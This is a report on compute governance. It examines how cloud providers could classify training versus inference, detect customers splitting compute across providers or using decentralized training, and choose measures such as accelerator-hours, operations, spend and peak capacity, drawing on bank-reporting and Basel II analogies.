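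These error rates apply to short recordings, but a provider can watch a customer for weeks. At a 1% false-alarm rate per five minutes, Kimpson and colleagues' method would raise about 260 false alarms in 90 days. Combining a whole day's evidence lowers the rate to 0.1% per day, or about one false alarm in three years. More data may not always help this much, because a job that looks like training in one recording will probably look like training in the next.

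Another problem is that nobody has published a test on a cluster of thousands of chips running labelled workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight GPUs. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on a single chip and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, if each of the example customer's 4,096 H100s had its own sensor, the provider would receive about 465 false alarms per hour. Large clusters should also be easier to classify in some ways, since they produce coordinated traffic and power swings that a single chip can't, but it is unclear whether this would outweigh the extra false alarms.

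### Customers who want the wrong label

Most of these results come from workloads that nobody had tried to disguise. A customer that wants to avoid a reporting duty or a ban may disguise training as something else, which lowers accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate for their hardest case was 48% to 88%, though an extra rule raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected between 43% and 87% of training under the hardest disguises that were new to it. Once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected all training that used that disguise. A published accuracy figure may therefore be out of date as soon as someone finds a new way to disguise training.

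So far, disguising training has substantially increased the computing it requires. The methods tested by Gargiulo and Kulp slowed training by 28 to 69%. For the example customer, whose reserved H100s cost $26.5 million, even the smallest slowdown would mean renting 39% more chip-hours for the same training, at a cost of about $10 million. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of day-long observations. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

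Disguising training as inference is expensive, and few companies would do it just to avoid a questionnaire. A classifier that tells the two apart may therefore be reliable enough if flagged customers only face a closer look. It is much less reliable when training is forbidden, because the customers who matter most would then be willing to pay for the disguise.

The provider also needs readings it can trust. Saleh K. (2026) points out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs expose little telemetry that remains trustworthy when a capable customer controls the machine. Power and network readings from the provider's own equipment are more trustworthy than counters on a bare-metal server.

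### Training that consists largely of inference

Even an honest customer may be unable to separate its training neatly from its inference, because reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the model. While the model is generating answers, its chips do the same work as chips running a chatbot.

Suppose the developer trains once on every answer the model writes. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. If utilization is 10% during writing and 40% during training, writing takes 57% of the chip time. If the developer trains on only one answer in five, writing rises to 63% of the operations and 87% of the chip time.

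A classifier that checked these chips at random moments would label 87% of the recordings as inference. Each label would correctly describe what the chip was doing at that moment, even though the customer was training a model the whole time. The ordinary training runs that Rahman and Tajdari describe are supervised learning and fine-tuning, so the accuracy they report may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

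Synthetic data creates a similar problem. A developer may use one model to write millions of textbook exercises and train another model on them months later. The EU counts much of the computing used to generate such data as training, but while the job runs it looks like any other bulk inference. In distillation, a smaller model is trained on the answers of a larger one, which may belong to someone else. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. In the records of Anthropic's cloud providers, those exchanges would look like normal customer traffic.

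The amount of computation can be small. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the larger model used 100 billion parameters per token, generating all the exchanges would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning and generating large synthetic datasets can take far more.

A provider might notice this kind of work because the chips generate text day and night while few messages leave the data center. In reinforcement learning, the training chips also have to send updated parameters to the chips that generate the answers. These signs would justify asking the customer about the work, but they would not prove that the text is used for training. A company translating its archives would also have chips generating text around the clock for no outside users.

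Training and inference are also harder to separate when they share a cluster. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. A chip could serve users in the afternoon and train a model at night. The provider would need to classify periods of use rather than whole customers or chips, and its ledger should have a category for mixed or unknown work.

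### Declarations with spot checks

The customer knows what it uses its chips for, so the provider could ask. The example customer might declare that its H100s are training one language model until a certain date, that its B200s run a chatbot, and that its A100s run small experiments. It could also state the sizes of the model and its training data, which the provider can compare with the chip-hours. Heim and colleagues suggest combining such declarations with classification and following up when the classifier is uncertain.

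When a customer describes a job, the classifier only has to check whether the readings fit that description, rather than identify an unknown job. The description can also cover reinforcement learning, which doesn't fit a simple choice between training and inference.

The provider could check a random sample of the customer's chip time. Suppose a customer declares only inference but spends 10% of its chip time on training. With 30 random half-minute checks and a classifier that always recognizes training, the chance of catching it at least once is 96%. If the classifier recognizes only 43% of the training, the lowest rate that Rahman and Tajdari found for unseen disguises, the chance is about 73%. If training takes up only 1% of the chip time, the chance is 26% even with the perfect classifier.

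At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%, a customer that runs only inference has a 61% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in 30 independent checks. A single flag should therefore lead to more checks or a question to the customer, not a report to the government.

Kimpson's method suits declarations especially well because it needs recordings only of the declared work, but those recordings have to be complete. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the system's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was later idle. That mistake is obvious, but a different setup error was harder to notice. It made the system miss all 188 episodes of undeclared training while raising no alarms on permitted work. A test with known training exposed the error, so a provider using this method should repeat such a test regularly. The provider would also need new recordings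 whenever the customer's declared work changed substantially, which is practical for a few very large customers but hardly for thousands.

### Counting everything

The provider could also skip classification and compare the customer's total compute with the threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. This requires no telemetry and no judgment about whether reinforcement learning counts as training or inference. The customer also can't lower that total by relabelling its work.

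A threshold on total computing will put many companies that only run models for users in the higher tier. If final training runs take about 6% of a large AI company's computing, its total will pass the threshold long before those runs alone would. A regulator could raise the threshold to compensate, but would then miss a developer that uses nearly all of its rented chips for one run.

For a due diligence tier, where a false positive means only some extra paperwork, counting training and inference together still seems better. A regulator may also have good reasons to know who runs AI services at very large scale. A duty that applies to particular models needs more precision. For that, the provider could use the total to choose which customers to ask, then rely on declarations and spot checks to find out what they used the computing power for.

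### The US reporting proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to distinguish training from inference. Providers would have had to check the identity of all foreign customers and file the reports on foreign customers' training that Executive Order 14110 had called for.

The reports would have covered transactions that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model whose capabilities might be useful for malicious cyber activity. The department intended to set the technical conditions for such models separately. A provider would have had to report who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training used, when it would start and end, and which accelerators it ran on.

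| What the provider needed to know | What its own records could provide |
|---|---|
| Whether the customer was foreign | identity documents and payment details, but not the clients of a reseller |
| Whether the work was training | a probable answer from telemetry, or the customer's declaration |
| How large the training run was | an estimate of the customer's total operations, but not of a single run |
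| Whether the model could help with cyberattacks | almost nothing |

The words "could result" potentially made the duty very broad. Anyone who rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days could perform 10²⁶ operations of training, even if they actually use the chips to run a chatbot. A provider that took the words literally could have reported every foreign customer with enough chips, without classifying their workloads, but the government would have received reports on many companies that weren't training models. Under a narrower reading, a provider would have had to report only training it knew about, which would have been very little if it asked customers few questions.

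The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when the order was revoked and the training reports lost their basis. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order that the revocation left in place, but no final rule appears to have followed. The remote-access rule of November 2026 largely avoids the need to separate training from inference, because its limit of 12 million TPP applies whether a restricted company trains models or runs them, apart from the exception for commercial recommender systems.

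## Finding compute that one provider cannot see

A provider's usage ledger covers only its own chips. At 40% utilization, the example customer's 4,096 reserved H100s perform 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for a single model. If the customer spread the same work evenly over three providers, each would record 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Egan and Heim wanted a first warning at 50% of the threshold, but each provider would record only 42% of it, so none would give the warning.

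Providers that compare ceiling estimates with the threshold would do slightly better. A third of the block has a ceiling of 1.05 × 10²⁵, so all three providers would have reason to ask the customer about its work. If the customer split the block evenly among four providers, each share's ceiling would fall to 7.9 × 10²⁴, and no provider would have reason to ask.

Splitting compute use across providers matters most for customers that are not far above the threshold. If a customer uses three providers and its total is three times the threshold, at least one provider must record the threshold amount. The largest AI companies use so much more than this that each of their main providers will notice them.

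Anyone who has every provider's figures can add up a customer's accelerator-hours, operations or spend. Adding the customer's peaks could overstate the most chips it held at once, because its peaks with different providers may come at different times. To find the combined peak, the providers would also have to compare when the customer held its chips.

### Why customers use several providers

Most customers who split their computing among providers have ordinary reasons. Chips were scarce in 2026, and a company that needs thousands may have to take them wherever they are available. Prices also differ widely. A company with two providers can keep its service running when one has an outage and bargain better when a contract ends.

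Electricity is another reason to spread training across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is difficult to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also prefer smaller contracts, because they can more easily find another customer if an AI company goes bankrupt.

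In 2024, Heim and colleagues described OpenAI as a partner of Microsoft, and Anthropic as a partner of AWS and Google. Both companies have since added providers. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years, on top of its much larger commitment to Microsoft, and Crusoe is building the Abilene site for OpenAI. Anthropic uses Amazon's Project Rainier, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and committed a month later to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The three best-known cloud companies therefore each have part of Anthropic's total computing use. The contract values don't show how much Anthropic used from each provider in any 90-day period.

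Some developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, own data centers and run much of their work on their own chips, so no outside provider bills them for it. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to escape a rule by classifying its use as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer.

### Jobs that divide without loss

Most of an AI company's computing consists of separate jobs. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Experiments don't need to exchange data with one another, and neither do copies of a chatbot, so a customer can split them among providers with little extra work beyond copying its data and adapting its software to each provider's chips.

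This kind of splitting affects a due diligence tier based on the customer's total computing, but not thresholds for a single model, because each provider's total is still an upper bound on any job it hosts.

Reinforcement learning is also easy to split among providers, although all the work goes into training one model. The chips that generate answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, so they don't have to wait for each new version. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way with more than 800 machines. The machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. If one provider had hosted all the updating and nothing else, it would have seen a fifth of the total.

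### What a single training run has to exchange

Dividing the rest of training is much harder. Each site usually trains a full copy of the model on part of every batch of data, a method called data parallelism. The sites have to average their gradients, the changes each computes for the model, at every step, as copies inside a single cluster do.

Suppose the example customer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on its 4,096 H100s, spread over three sites. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 200 gigabytes. With a common exchange method, each site sends four thirds of that amount, or 267 gigabytes, at every step. If each batch has 16 million tokens, the chips need about six seconds to process it at 40% utilization. Sending 267 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 213 seconds, so the chips would be idle 97% of the time.

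A company can solve this by buying a faster connection. To complete the exchange in six seconds, the customer's sites would need about 360 gigabits per second. Epoch AI worked through a far larger case, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, with 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters. Each batch has 1.1 billion tokens and takes about five seconds to process.
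2. To delay training by at most 5%, the sites have to finish each exchange in a quarter of a second.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber, so distance uses up only a tenth of that time.
4. Sending the gradients in the remaining time takes about 6 million gigabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.
5. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

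Distance is not a serious obstacle for a company that can lay its own fiber. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data center buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, since a network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits in more places.

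### Exchanging less, and less often

Companies without dedicated fiber can instead reduce the amount of data they send between sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. The sites then compare their copies with the version they all started from, average the differences, use the average to update that version, and continue training from there.

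They can also compress what they send. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. A site can save whatever it left out and add it to a later message. For the three-site example with a 10-gigabit connection, the savings would be:

| Method | Computing between exchanges | Time per exchange | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
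| Exchange at every step, 16-bit | 6 seconds | 213 seconds | 37 times as long |
| Every 100 steps, 16-bit | 593 seconds | 213 seconds | 36% |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 593 seconds | 53 seconds | 9% |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit | 2,963 seconds | 53 seconds | 2% |

Sites can avoid even these delays by sending data while they compute. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps. A central program merges the fragments from whichever sites are ready and doesn't wait for the others. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure.

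But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the model worse. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. At the same rate, three sites would need about 24% more operations to train an equally good model, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as many. Newer results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% with it and 64.4% with conventional training. However, the largest models in the paper's comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so the loss at frontier scale is unknown.

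Looser coordination also makes it easier to use whatever chips are free. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run that started with four groups of chips and at times had 16. It finished in 62% of the original time with no clear loss of quality. A provider that supplied only some of the temporary groups would see occasional chip rentals and little sign of a long training run.

### The largest published runs

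*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own distant clusters from communities that pool computing power over the internet. The paper treats both as a challenge for governance, since large single data centers are easy to detect and belong to few companies. The published results cover both kinds:

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Operations | Chips and connection | Reported loss |
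|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s at 14 internet nodes | 18% of time spent synchronizing |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 17 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s; 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 5.5% of time spent synchronizing |
| Google, April 2026 | 12 billion; tokens not announced | unknown | four US regions; 2 to 5 gigabits per second | none reported for this run |
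| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections | 37% fewer tokens per unit of computing power than on H100s in one place |

The operations come from the usual six per parameter for each token.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) calls its training run the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), which develops similar technology, disputes this because it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit per second. But the amount of computation depends on the number of training tokens as well as the model's size, so the larger model did not necessarily take more.

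Covenant-72B participants exchanged results after every 20 minutes of computing. Each sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Even so, each participant's changes came to about 2 gigabytes. Downloading those of 19 others at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes, much longer than the reported 70 seconds, so the bandwidth figures deserve some caution. Perhaps the bandwidth limits applied to each GPU rather than to each participant.

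Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Overall, it was comparable to LLaMA-2-70B, a good model released three years earlier, in 2023, and much better than previous models trained over the internet.

Some of the computing did not contribute to the model. On average, 24.4 participants submitted results in each round, but the system used results from only 16.9. If all participants had equal hardware, their providers would together have counted 44% more computing than went into the model.

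*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that split the model itself, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages of layers and gave each machine only one stage. Each machine compressed its intermediate results to about a hundredth of their size before passing them to the next stage. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. Because no participant held the whole model, a provider that rented a machine to one of them couldn't have learned from that machine how large the run was.

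In none of these examples did a frontier developer split one model between competing cloud companies. But Google used the kind of connections that data centers can already get without building a new network, so a customer with three providers could probably split a model of that size among them.

### How far internet training could scale

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and less than a hundredth of the US threshold. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional ones. The computation used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If Covenant-72B's successors also grew 20-fold per year, one would reach the EU's threshold in 2027.

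Epoch AI considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle than finding enough chips. It used two earlier networks to estimate how many volunteers and investors might contribute:

| Comparison | Scale | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin mining | about $30 billion of equipment | about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

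Both would exceed the EU's threshold, and a network as large as Bitcoin's would also exceed 10²⁶. Still, Epoch AI thinks internet training is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. Large AI companies have little reason to use it because they can afford more efficient data centers. A company that rents a few large clusters from different providers is a more urgent concern for regulators, because it can pass a legal threshold with existing methods.

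### What the remedies would find

To see what each remedy would add, suppose the customer performs 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations with each of three providers. It also owns 1,000 H100s, which perform another 3.1 × 10²⁴ at 40% utilization. Its true total is then 1.57 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Remedy | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's declaration | 1.57 × 10²⁵, if accurate | anything the customer leaves out |
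| Reports from all three providers to a central body | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | the owned chips |
| Private matching between two of the providers | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | the third provider and the owned chips |
| Chip sales records | 1,000 H100s, with a ceiling of 7.7 × 10²⁴ | the rented chips and how hard the owned chips worked |

The easiest way for a provider to find compute it cannot see is to ask the customer to declare its total use across all providers and its own hardware. A developer that might reach the EU's threshold already has to estimate the computation used to train its model, wherever the training took place. The provider would need to specify the unit, the weight given to each type of chip and the counting period, and could make an accurate answer a condition of the contract.

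The provider can check the customer's declared total only against its own records. It would notice a total smaller than the usage it recorded, but not one that left out a contract with another provider. An independent auditor could compare the total with the customer's invoices.

Customers may reasonably object to telling one supplier how much they buy from another. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and also competes with it, so it would learn something about Anthropic's plans and bargaining position from such a disclosure. The customer could instead declare only whether its total is above the threshold, and give the breakdown to the auditor or regulator.

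Providers could report each large customer's usage to a regulator, which would add up the figures. They would all need to use the same units and the same customer identifier, such as the tax number that Egan and Heim propose that providers collect. The regulator would also have to avoid counting resold chips twice.

Providers must start reporting a customer's use well below the threshold. If they reported only customers above 10²⁵ operations, the regulator would receive no report on the example customer. If they reported from 10²⁴, the regulator would receive at least one report on any customer that reached 10²⁵ with ten or fewer providers, because at least one provider must have supplied a tenth or more of the total. The other providers' shares could still be too small to report automatically, so the regulator would need the power to ask them about a customer once it had received one report.

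A lower limit would lead to reports on many more customers. Performing 10²⁴ operations takes about 325 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization, which would cost around $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Many companies that will never train a frontier model spend that much.

Competitors wouldn't see each other's figures, so the objection about competition is weaker than it is for direct sharing. The confidentiality risk is greater, because one database would show how much computing power nearly every large AI company uses. It would also lack figures from foreign providers unless their governments either required them to report or shared the figures.

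### What happened with bank reports

Banks have worked with a similar system for decades. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, and some customers responded by spreading their cash over several accounts, banks or days. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986, though Egan and Heim attribute the ban to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which amended the earlier law.

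According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Compute providers should expect the same, because customers have no reason to avoid a threshold that nobody enforces.

Cash reports alone can miss large totals split between banks. If someone deposits $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day, neither deposit requires a report, although together they exceed the $10,000 threshold. Banks must also report suspicious activity, which gives the authorities a chance of noticing such a pattern. A compute provider could similarly report a customer that stops just below the reporting threshold and can't explain why.

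The crime of structuring depends on purpose. A shop that deposits $8,000 every evening because that is what it earned has done nothing wrong. An equivalent rule for computing should also depend on purpose, since price, scarcity and resilience are good reasons to use several providers. It could prohibit customers from splitting work to avoid a check, while those who split it for ordinary reasons would only have to declare their total computing use.

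Computing should be easier to track than cash in one respect, because relatively few companies can supply thousands of accelerators. But a central body still needs money and staff. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, which receives the banks' reports, had a 2024 budget of $229 million, including funding for 350 employees.

### Matching customers privately

Providers could also compare records without giving them to a government. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Both companies must use the same identifier for each customer.

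A match shows that a customer has two providers but not how much it uses in total. For that, the providers need a way to add their figures without revealing them. In one standard method, each provider splits its figure into random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. With the example customer's operations in units of 10²⁴:

| | Real figure | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C |
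|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.5 | −2.3 |
| Provider B | 4.2 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Provider C | 4.2 | −1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Sum | 12.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Each provider announces only the sum of its own column. The three sums add up to 12.6, or 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, but no provider can tell from the numbers it received how much of the rest came from each of the other two. This protection fails with only two providers, since each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. A more elaborate version would reveal only whether the total is above the threshold.

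Cryptography can't verify the figures that providers enter or include usage at providers that don't take part. When there is a match, each provider also learns that its customer buys from a competitor.

US antitrust law may restrict this kind of cooperation. Egan and Heim find some encouragement in a statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But information about an attack is much less commercially sensitive than how much a customer buys. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance, and perhaps legal protection, before providers begin cooperating. A neutral operator that tells providers only which customers need a closer check would reduce the risk, but the arrangement would then closely resemble a central body.

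### Chips that customers own

A company that owns its accelerators has no rental bill, so a regulator would have to start with hardware sales. Chip manufacturers and server makers know who bought which models and when. If they reported large sales, the regulator could add each company's owned capacity to its rented capacity. Egan and Heim thought extending their scheme to hardware suppliers and in-house computing would probably require new legal authority.

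A sales record gives the number of chips sold but not how much computing they do. For the 1,000 owned H100s, the regulator could calculate only their maximum, 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, which is two and a half times what they performed in the example. The owner may also have sold some chips, stored them or rented them to someone else. The regulator has to subtract rented chips from the owner's total, or it will count them twice. Records of later transfers would help, but they would require buyers of used chips to report as well.

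Some large owners, such as Google and Amazon, have their own accelerators made and install them in their own data centers, so the regulator would need production or installation records for those chips instead of sales records. Manufacturers would object that a list of sales reveals their customers and market shares, and buyers would object that it reveals their expansion plans. Sending the records only to the regulator, some months after delivery, would reduce both concerns but delay any warning.

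For companies this large, the regulator could require the data center division to keep the same kind of ledger as an outside provider, treating the company's AI laboratory as its customer. The ledger would show how many hours the laboratory held the chips, and sales or installation records would provide an independent check on how many chips the ledger should list.

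## Comparing the measures and how easily each can be lowered

A provider with a complete usage ledger can measure a customer's size in accelerator-hours, operations, spend or peak concurrent capacity. The choice matters most when a customer is large by one measure but not by another.

### Four customers, ranked four ways

This can be seen in four invented customers over a counting period of one year. A laboratory trains a model on 8,192 H100s for 60 days. A company serves models to users on 2,000 H100s all year. A university's researchers use 300 H100s on average and 1,000 at peak. The fourth is the example customer, which here rents nothing outside its 90 days and pays half its bill with promotional credits.

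Suppose the lab and the example customer achieve 40% utilization, the serving company 15% and the university 20%. The lab and the serving company pay $3 per H100-hour for reserved chips. The university needs chips at irregular times, so it pays the list price of $7.

| Customer | H100-equivalent hours (million) | Operations (FLOP) | Amount paid ($ million) | Peak (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
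| Lab | 11.8 (2nd) | 1.68 × 10²⁵ (1st) | 35.4 (2nd) | 8,192 (1st) |
| Serving company | 17.5 (1st) | 9.4 × 10²⁴ (3rd) | 52.6 (1st) | 2,000 (3rd) |
| University | 2.6 (4th) | 1.9 × 10²⁴ (4th) | 18.4 (4th) | 1,000 (4th) |
| Example customer | 11.4 (3rd) | 1.62 × 10²⁵ (2nd) | 21.0 (3rd) | 6,434 (2nd) |

The serving company ranks first by hours and spend but third by operations and peak capacity. Without its credits, the example customer would have paid $42.0 million, more than the lab. The university paid almost as much as the example customer, although it held less than a quarter as much computing.

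The figures in the operations column depend on the provider knowing each customer's real utilization. If the provider instead applied a 40% default to everyone, the serving company's total would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁵ and the company would rank first again. A single default multiplies every customer's weighted hours by the same number, so the ranking by operations would always match the ranking by weighted hours.

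Suppose a regulator wants to find customers that may be training large models. It converts the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations into the other units, assuming 90 days of H100s at 40% utilization and $3 per hour. This gives thresholds of 7.0 million weighted hours, $21.1 million in spend and a peak of 3,250 H100-equivalents. The lab exceeds all four thresholds and the university exceeds none. The serving company exceeds the thresholds for hours and spend, even though it trains nothing. The example customer exceeds all but the spend threshold, which it misses by about $84,000 because of its credits.

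### Five tests

| Test | Accelerator-hours, weighted | Operations | Spend | Peak concurrent capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability before use | good for reservations, poor for on-demand use | only a ceiling | partial, since credits and discounts can come later | good |
| Accuracy | high for chips held, low for work done | fair for training, poor for inference without telemetry | exact in dollars, poor for computing | high once the interval and sites are fixed |
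| Comparability across providers | good with a shared table of weights | poor without shared assumptions | poor | good with shared weights and interval |
| Ease of audit | easy | hard | easiest | moderate |
| Cost of lowering the reading | high | almost none for an unchecked claim, some with telemetry | almost none | moderate |

**Availability before use.** A provider knows how many chips it has promised a customer before the first job starts, and it can limit how many more the customer may start on demand. Egan and Heim note that contracts often specify the total amount of computing as well. The example customer's reservation alone is 8.8 million hours, so the provider could tell at signing that the customer would pass 7.0 million. If the lab rented the same chips on demand, it would not pass 7.0 million until day 36, when its training run was more than half finished. The serving company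 would take 146 days. Before use, the provider can calculate only the maximum number of operations, because it cannot yet measure utilization.

**Accuracy.** Errors in accelerator-hours are mostly clerical, such as counting reserved servers twice, and a provider can find and correct them. But accurate hours can still be a poor guide to work done. The serving company held 49% more chip time than the lab but performed 44% fewer operations. An estimate of operations captures this difference only if the utilization figure is right. The 40% default is correct for the lab but 2.7 times the true figure for the serving company. Peak capacity is as accurate as the hours, although the example customer's figure ranges from 5,277 to 6,434 depending on the interval. Spend is accurate to the cent, but the same sum could buy 14 times as many H100-hours at the lowest price quoted earlier as at the highest.

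**Comparability.** Two providers using the same table of chip weights should calculate the same weighted hours for the same rentals. For peak capacity, they also have to agree on an interval and on which sites to combine. To count operations, they have to agree on how to treat utilization, numerical precision and recomputation, and two careful providers' counts could easily differ by a factor of two. Spend is the least comparable measure, since the same customer could pay two providers very different prices for identical chips.

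**Ease of audit.** Financial auditors already check revenue, and they can compare a ledger's hours with the invoices. To audit peak capacity, they also need the scheduler's start and stop times. To audit a count of operations, someone has to examine telemetry that no customer paid for or disputed and find out which precision the customer used.

### What a customer loses by lowering each reading

Suppose the lab wants to fall below each threshold while still performing its 1.68 × 10²⁵ operations.

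Spend is the easiest measure to lower. If the lab and its provider agreed on $1.78 per hour instead of $3, the bill would fall to $21.0 million without the lab giving up any chips, and the provider could take the remaining $14 million in another form, such as shares. Calculating spend at list prices would expose this, but the result would be a form of weighted hours.

The lab could also bring its estimated operations below 10²⁵ by claiming an average utilization of 23%. It can do this without changing its workload if the provider accepts the claim. If the provider reads telemetry instead, the lab would have to alter the workload to distort the readings. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could do this for some measurements of chips, power and network traffic, but that it would probably slow their work.

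To lower its peak below 3,250 H100s, the lab would have to train more slowly. It could do the same work in the same total chip-hours by using 3,234 chips for 152 days, but the model would arrive three months later. If chips and training methods together improve threefold per year, a competitor that started three months after the lab could match its result with about 24% less chip time. A company racing to release a model would probably rather do the paperwork than wait, but a government laboratory with no commercial rival might not mind the delay.

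Accelerator-hours are the hardest measure to lower. The lab would have to give up 40% of its chip time or move it to another provider or its own building. In principle it could do the same work in fewer hours by using the chips better, but it would need 67% utilization, well above the 56% of the best training run cited earlier. It could also switch to chips whose official weight is too low for its kind of work, but that would lower the reading only by the size of the error in the weight, which the regulator can correct.

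### What banks did with their own estimates

These costs suggest that a measure based on counting is harder to manipulate than one based on estimation. Bank regulation offers a way to test this, because regulators have applied both kinds of measure to the same banks at the same time.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the older, standard approach, the amount depends on broad categories of loan. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and it needed less capital when the estimate was lower. Supervisors had to approve every model.

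*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used German loan records from 2008 to 2012 to examine what happened. Supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. Banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but the estimates affected how much capital they needed only for loans under the new rules.

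| Loans held by banks using the new rules | Average estimated default probability | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate affects capital | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.76% |
| Estimate does not affect capital | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.92% |

Banks' estimates of default probability were too low for loans where the estimate affected capital and somewhat too high for other loans. The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same firm in the same year. The estimated default probability was still 22 to 29% lower when it affected capital. Banks charged higher interest rates on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

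The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, while the actual rate was 0.53%. For the same firm, banks with little capital to spare also gave lower estimates than better-capitalized banks. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

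Most of the bias that Behn and colleagues found was in loans made after the reform. Banks did not noticeably cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new rules, a change that supervisors would have spotted. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and one possible explanation involves no dishonesty. The bank whose model was most optimistic about a borrower could offer the best terms and won the business, so the recorded estimates were the most optimistic ones.

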